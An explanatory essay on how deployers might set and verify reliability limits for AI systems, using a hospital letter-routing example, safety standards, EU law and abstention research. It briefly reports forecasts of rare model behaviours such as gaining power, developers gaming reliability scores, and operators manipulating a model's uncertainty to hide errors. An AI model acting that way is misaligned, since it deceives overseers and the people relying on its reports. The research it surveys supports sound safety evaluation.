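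CVaR is even harder to verify, because a few extreme cases missing from the data could raise it a lot. After 1,000 letters, the hospital can be 95% sure only that no more than 0.3% of future letters will take longer than the slowest one it has seen. If a lost letter could take 100 days, that 0.3% alone could add 6 days to CVaR at α = 0.05. The hospital therefore could not verify a four-day limit with this much data, even if the product were perfect.

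The hospital can do better without more letters by limiting how bad a failure can be. If staff find and deliver every unresolved letter within 30 days, the unseen part of the tail can add at most 1.8 days. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder, 2026) uses a similar idea in convex optimisation, where Lawrence and colleagues had shown that choosing by performance on held-out data can fail catastrophically. Held-out data may never include the rare cases that matter, so the paper's method clips a model's output in use whenever it strays too far from that of a fixed reference model. Clipping allows a reliable choice among candidates whose unclipped tails nobody could have measured.

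Otherwise the hospital can collect more of the cases it is worried about, accept lower confidence, or relax the limit. If it relaxes the limit after seeing the results, it should test again on new letters, because the original error probability no longer applies.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A language model that answers a billion questions may give harmful answers that are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these answers from much smaller samples. For each test question, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, however small, either by sampling repeatedly or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer. Even if a thousand questions produce no harmful answer, these estimates can show which questions came closest.

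The forecast extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. If p is the probability for one question, Jones and colleagues use the score −log(−log p) and find that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by about the same ratio. Suppose that among 1,000 questions the tenth highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so extending the line gives a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 questions, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

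Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted behaviour like helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, or taking actions to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. By contrast, the methods above give no useful information about failure rates much lower than three divided by the number of trials.

The forecast can extend this far because it assumes that the straight line continues and that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Users who search for ways to make the model misbehave would break the second assumption. The forecast also depends heavily on a few extreme values. If the highest probability in the example were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a million questions would fall from 6.5% to 1.3%. A deployer could reasonably use the forecast to reject a system or to decide which questions to test more heavily,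 but because it has no guaranteed error rate, it would be weak evidence that a system meets a strict limit.

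## What a reliability limit costs and who should set it

When the hospital requires at least 85% accuracy on handwriting, it moves from system A to system B. Over 10,000 letters, A makes 580 errors, 180 on typed letters and 400 on handwritten ones. B makes 640 errors, 540 on typed letters and 100 on handwritten ones. The limit therefore prevents 300 errors on handwritten letters but adds 360 on typed ones, a net increase of 60. The hospital accepts 1.2 extra errors on typed letters for each error it avoids on handwritten ones.

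If a handwritten mistake does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a typed one, perhaps because staff take longer to notice it, B does less harm in total. B also costs one unit more to buy, so the reduction in harm has to be worth at least that much.

### The price of one more point

Suppose the hospital could divide its letters at random between two products, which would give it a continuous range of options. Let V(r) be the lowest average error rate it can reach if at most r per cent of handwritten letters go wrong. The Lagrange multiplier of the limit is

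> λ = −dV/dr

This is the average accuracy that the hospital gives up for each point by which it tightens the limit. The prices per 10,000 letters are:

| Move | Handwritten errors avoided | Typed errors added | Typed errors per handwritten error avoided | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 300 | 360 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| B to C | 20 | 180 | 9 | 0.8 |

The last two columns give the same information, because the exchange rate is 1 + λ/β, where β is the group's share of cases (0.1 here). If the board lowered its floor on average accuracy to 92% to move from B to C, it would be treating a handwritten mistake as at least nine times as bad as a typed one. Few boards would choose that ratio if they saw it, but it is easy to miss in a proposal to raise a minimum from 90% to 92%.

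The multiplier λ also shows whether a limit binds. If the hospital allows errors on more than 40% of handwritten letters, A meets the limit, V is flat and λ is zero. At a limit of 15%, the best blend sends five-sixths of the letters to B, makes errors on exactly 15% of handwritten letters and has an average error rate of 6.3%. Tightening the limit further would reduce average accuracy, so λ is positive.

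When the hospital chooses from a short list of finished products, a limit can affect the choice even if the chosen product is well inside it. B's error rate on handwriting is 10%, five percentage points below the limit, so a slight change in the limit would not affect which product the hospital chooses or the average performance it gets. But removing the limit would lead the hospital back to A. The hospital should therefore compare whole steps of the staircase, as the table does.

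Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds suggest how this trade-off can behave in real systems. Switching from ordinary training to Group DRO at standard settings did not reduce average accuracy. A stronger penalty then reduced it by about 0.1 points for each further point of worst-group accuracy, and the adjustment for group size reduced it by about 0.5 points for each further point. These three training recipes don't trace a full frontier, but a deployer who saw only the first step would badly underestimate the loss of average accuracy in the last.

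### Deriving a limit from the harm

Even when the hospital knows how much average performance it would lose under a stricter limit, it still has to decide how many failures it can tolerate. Safety engineers start from the harm a failure could cause. Guidance from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes the usual steps for industrial control systems: identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, decide how much the risk must fall, and assign a maximum failure rate to each protective system.

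The hospital could do the same. Suppose it will tolerate one patient a year coming to serious harm through misrouting. Suppose also that it receives 2,000 urgent letters a year, and that one misrouted urgent letter in 20 leads to serious harm because staff catch the others in time. It can then tolerate 20 misrouted urgent letters a year, which sets the limit at 1%. If staff caught fewer and one in five led to serious harm, the limit would have to be 0.25%.

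IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts the results of such calculations into four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, the strictest, a protective system that is needed no more than about once a year may have a probability of failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ each time it is needed. A system that works continuously may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A year has about 10⁴ hours, so this is roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per year, nearly the same as the first range. Secondary sources disagree about the first range. Rabanser and colleagues quote a probability below 10⁻⁵, and HSE puts the lowest permissible claim at 10⁻⁶, so a deployer who wants to use the figure should check the standard.

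Aviation sets a separate limit for each degree of severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these orders of magnitude:

| Failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 10⁻⁷ |
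| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure comes from a tolerated accident rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing that rate equally among the conditions gives each a limit of 10⁻⁷/100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

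All these figures depend on the unit of exposure. Aviation statistics may count accidents per flight, per departure or per hour, and the Federation prefers hours because time exposed to risk relates best to people's lives. A fixed limit per hour allows ten times as much risk on a ten-hour flight as on a one-hour flight. Likewise, an AI agent with an independent 1% chance of a serious error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in a 100-step task. A 1% limit therefore means little until the deployer says whether it applies to a step, a task, a customer or a year.

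### Why machine learning can't simply copy the numbers

Machine learning often has no agreed scale for the severity of failures. In aviation, each class of failure must be 100 times rarer than the next less severe class, so a catastrophe must be a million times rarer than a minor failure. The severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues chose for AI agents differ by a factor of only four. Neither ratio is obviously right for a deleted customer record or a wrong refund.

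Nobody could test directly for the aviation figure either, since the test would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead show that a design meets it by analysing combinations of faults. The FAA does not normally allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is, so its calculations usually involve several failures together. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a billion. Three copies of the same language model would offer much less protection, because they are likely to misread the same letter.

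Even aviation does not quantify every risk. The FAA describes its numerical probabilities as guidelines and says that meeting them may not be enough to show that a design complies. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For integrated or complex systems that cannot be tested exhaustively, it accepts controls on the development process, with more rigour where a failure would be more serious. Similarly, a deployer of an AI agent could forbid it to delete data that has no backup, without having to estimate how often it would try.

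Another approach is to look at what the products can do and pick the strictest limit on the staircase that sacrifices little extra average performance. This avoids demanding the impossible and still gains the reliability that requires little sacrifice, but it makes the tolerable level of harm depend on what suppliers currently offer. British safety practice combines the two approaches. It sets a level of risk that nobody may exceed, and below that level it requires the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which in effect means until the multiplier is out of proportion to the benefit. That seems a sensible model for AI too, provided that the deployer sets the outer limit before looking at the products.

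### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain consistent performance in these areas throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, to achieve this. Article 15 sets no numerical limit. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand, so the provider is the first to choose a number.

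These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

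### Who should choose

The developer knows most about how the system works and can run one large test on behalf of thousands of customers, none of whom could afford it alone. But it doesn't know what effects a failure will have in each customer's use of the system, and a stricter limit delays its sales. Developers sometimes accept that delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Deployers know the consequences much better. A hospital knows how many of its letters are urgent, who checks them and how quickly a mistake comes to light. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations should require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot into production. However, a deployer may bear only part of the harm. A hospital that counts the staff time needed to correct a mistake, but not the weeks the patient loses, will set the limit too loosely.

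Liability can narrow that gap. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who bought a full-fare ticket after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. Liability works where the customer can identify the error and prove the loss, which a patient whose letter went missing may be unable to do.

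A regulator can count harm to people outside the contract and require a common scale of severity so that suppliers' claims can be compared. But it is poorly placed to choose one error rate for every use. In the calculation above, the right limit on urgent letters was 1% or 0.25%, depending on how many mistakes the staff caught, and a regulator would have to set one limit for both kinds of hospital. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers may optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that a good score could be used to justify deploying a system too early.

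The people affected have the strongest claim to decide, since they bear the harm, but they do not all want the same thing. Moving from A to B triples the risk for patients whose doctors type, from 2% to 6%. Other patients gain a great deal, so the move isn't levelling down. But a vote among patients might well favour A, because nine letters in ten are typed. A patient who didn't know how their doctor wrote would also face a slightly lower risk with A, at 5.8% against 6.4%. Consulting patients is a good way to learn how bad each kind of mistake is, but a majority vote gives a small group little protection.

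In aviation, the regulator sets how rare each degree of harm must be, and the manufacturer identifies the possible failures, classifies them and shows that each is rare enough. For AI, a similar division is probably better than leaving the whole choice to one party. A public body would set the tolerable harm after consulting those affected, the deployer would convert it into an error rate for its own mix of cases and its own checks, and the developer would supply the test results.

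### Stricter limits for more autonomous systems

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who approves each action catches some of the failures. HSE's figures for industrial operators give a rough idea of how much. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in 10 times it is needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, once in 100 may be achievable.

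If a reviewer misses one bad action in 10, removing the reviewer multiplies the harm by 10, so the limit on the agent must be 10 times stricter to compensate. For an excellent reviewer who misses one in 100, the factor is 100. An agent allowed to make a serious error on 1% of tasks under review would therefore be allowed one on only 0.1% or 0.01% of tasks when it acts alone.

These factors are uncertain. HSE's operators respond to an alarm, whereas someone who reviews an agent's work usually has to notice the mistake without one, which is probably harder. Cases that are difficult for the agent may also be difficult for the reviewer. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew errors, and instead asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. A deployer could insert known mistakes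 into the work its reviewers check and measure how many they catch.

### Abstaining and handing over

A system that fails the limit may still be usable if it can pass difficult cases to a person. In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. This usually raises accuracy on the cases it answers, but the gain can go mostly to groups for which the system was already accurate.

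Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often, but on CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell. On MultiNLI, when the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

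Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin is between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margin in some group, accuracy on the answered cases is

> A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition (as the normal distribution does), accuracy rises with the threshold τ if it is at least 50% without abstention, and falls otherwise. Below 50%, the centre of the distribution is on the wrong side of zero, so most of the predictions that pass a high threshold are confident mistakes.

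Suppose system A's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the hospital sets τ = 1. Out of 10,000 letters:

| Outcome | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| A routes correctly | 7,686 | 228 |
| A misroutes | 10 | 105 |
| Staff receive | 1,304 | 667 |

Accuracy on the letters that A routes rises from 94.2% to 98.6% overall, but only from 60% to 68% on handwriting. Across all letters, A keeps 84% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it kept the same shares in every group, its accuracy on handwriting would be 86%. Jones and colleagues found that ordinary models fell well short of a benchmark of this kind on the worst group. For a doctor whose letters A gets right only 40% of the time, the counts of right and wrong answers kept on handwriting would swap, to 105 right and 228 wrong in every 1,000 letters. Accuracy on the letters A routes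 would then fall from 40% to 32%.

Raising the threshold slightly from zero removes borderline cases, about as many right as wrong. This removes a large share of the errors in a group that has few, but removing the same number makes little difference in a group that has many. A's error rate is 20 times as high on handwriting as on typed letters, so by Jones and colleagues' result, borderline cases must be at least 20 times as common in handwriting for it to do as well as the benchmark. In this example they are only eight times as common.

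These accuracies leave out the letters that the model declines. Abstaining can never increase the number of letters that A itself misroutes, and on handwriting it reduces that number from 400 to 105. The outcome for patients also depends on how accurately staff route the declined letters. If staff misroute 1% of them, the final error rate on handwriting is 11.2%, within the limit of 15%. If they misroute 10%, it rises to 17.2% and exceeds the limit, although the system and staff together still make only about 312 errors in 10,000 letters, far fewer than A or B would make alone. Staff must route 1,971 letters under this arrangement, and their time may cost more than buying B.

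Handover can also create a new inequality, because the system passes two-thirds of handwritten letters to staff but only a seventh of typed ones. If letters wait in a queue for staff, patients whose doctors write by hand will wait longer. Jones and colleagues leave the drawbacks of abstention and differences in coverage between groups to later work. A hospital that allows handover should apply its error limit to every letter in a group, including those that staff handle, and set a separate limit on waiting times. It should also set a maximum handover rate, because a system could otherwise avoid routing errors by passing every letter to staff.

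One remedy is to make the system's accuracy similar across groups before letting it abstain. When Jones and colleagues did this with Group DRO, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as the models abstained more. It nearly matched the benchmark, with small gaps on Waterbirds and the X-rays, but Group DRO needs group labels in training. The experiments used image networks and BERT, so they are only indirect evidence about current language models.

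Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), explains that calibration alone cannot correct errors in how a model ranks its cases. If a correction lowers confidence scores of 90% to 70% and scores of 80% to 60%, the scores may match the success rate better. But a hospital that hands over the fifth of letters with the lowest scores will hand over the same letters as before, because their ranking has not changed.

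The thesis also shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. A lender could make its model report low confidence for applicants from one district and leave their applications waiting without formally refusing them. Rabanser's defence combines a calibration check with cryptographic proof that the lender ran the model it claims. The calibration check works because a model made to report low confidence on cases it predicts well will be right more often than that confidence implies.
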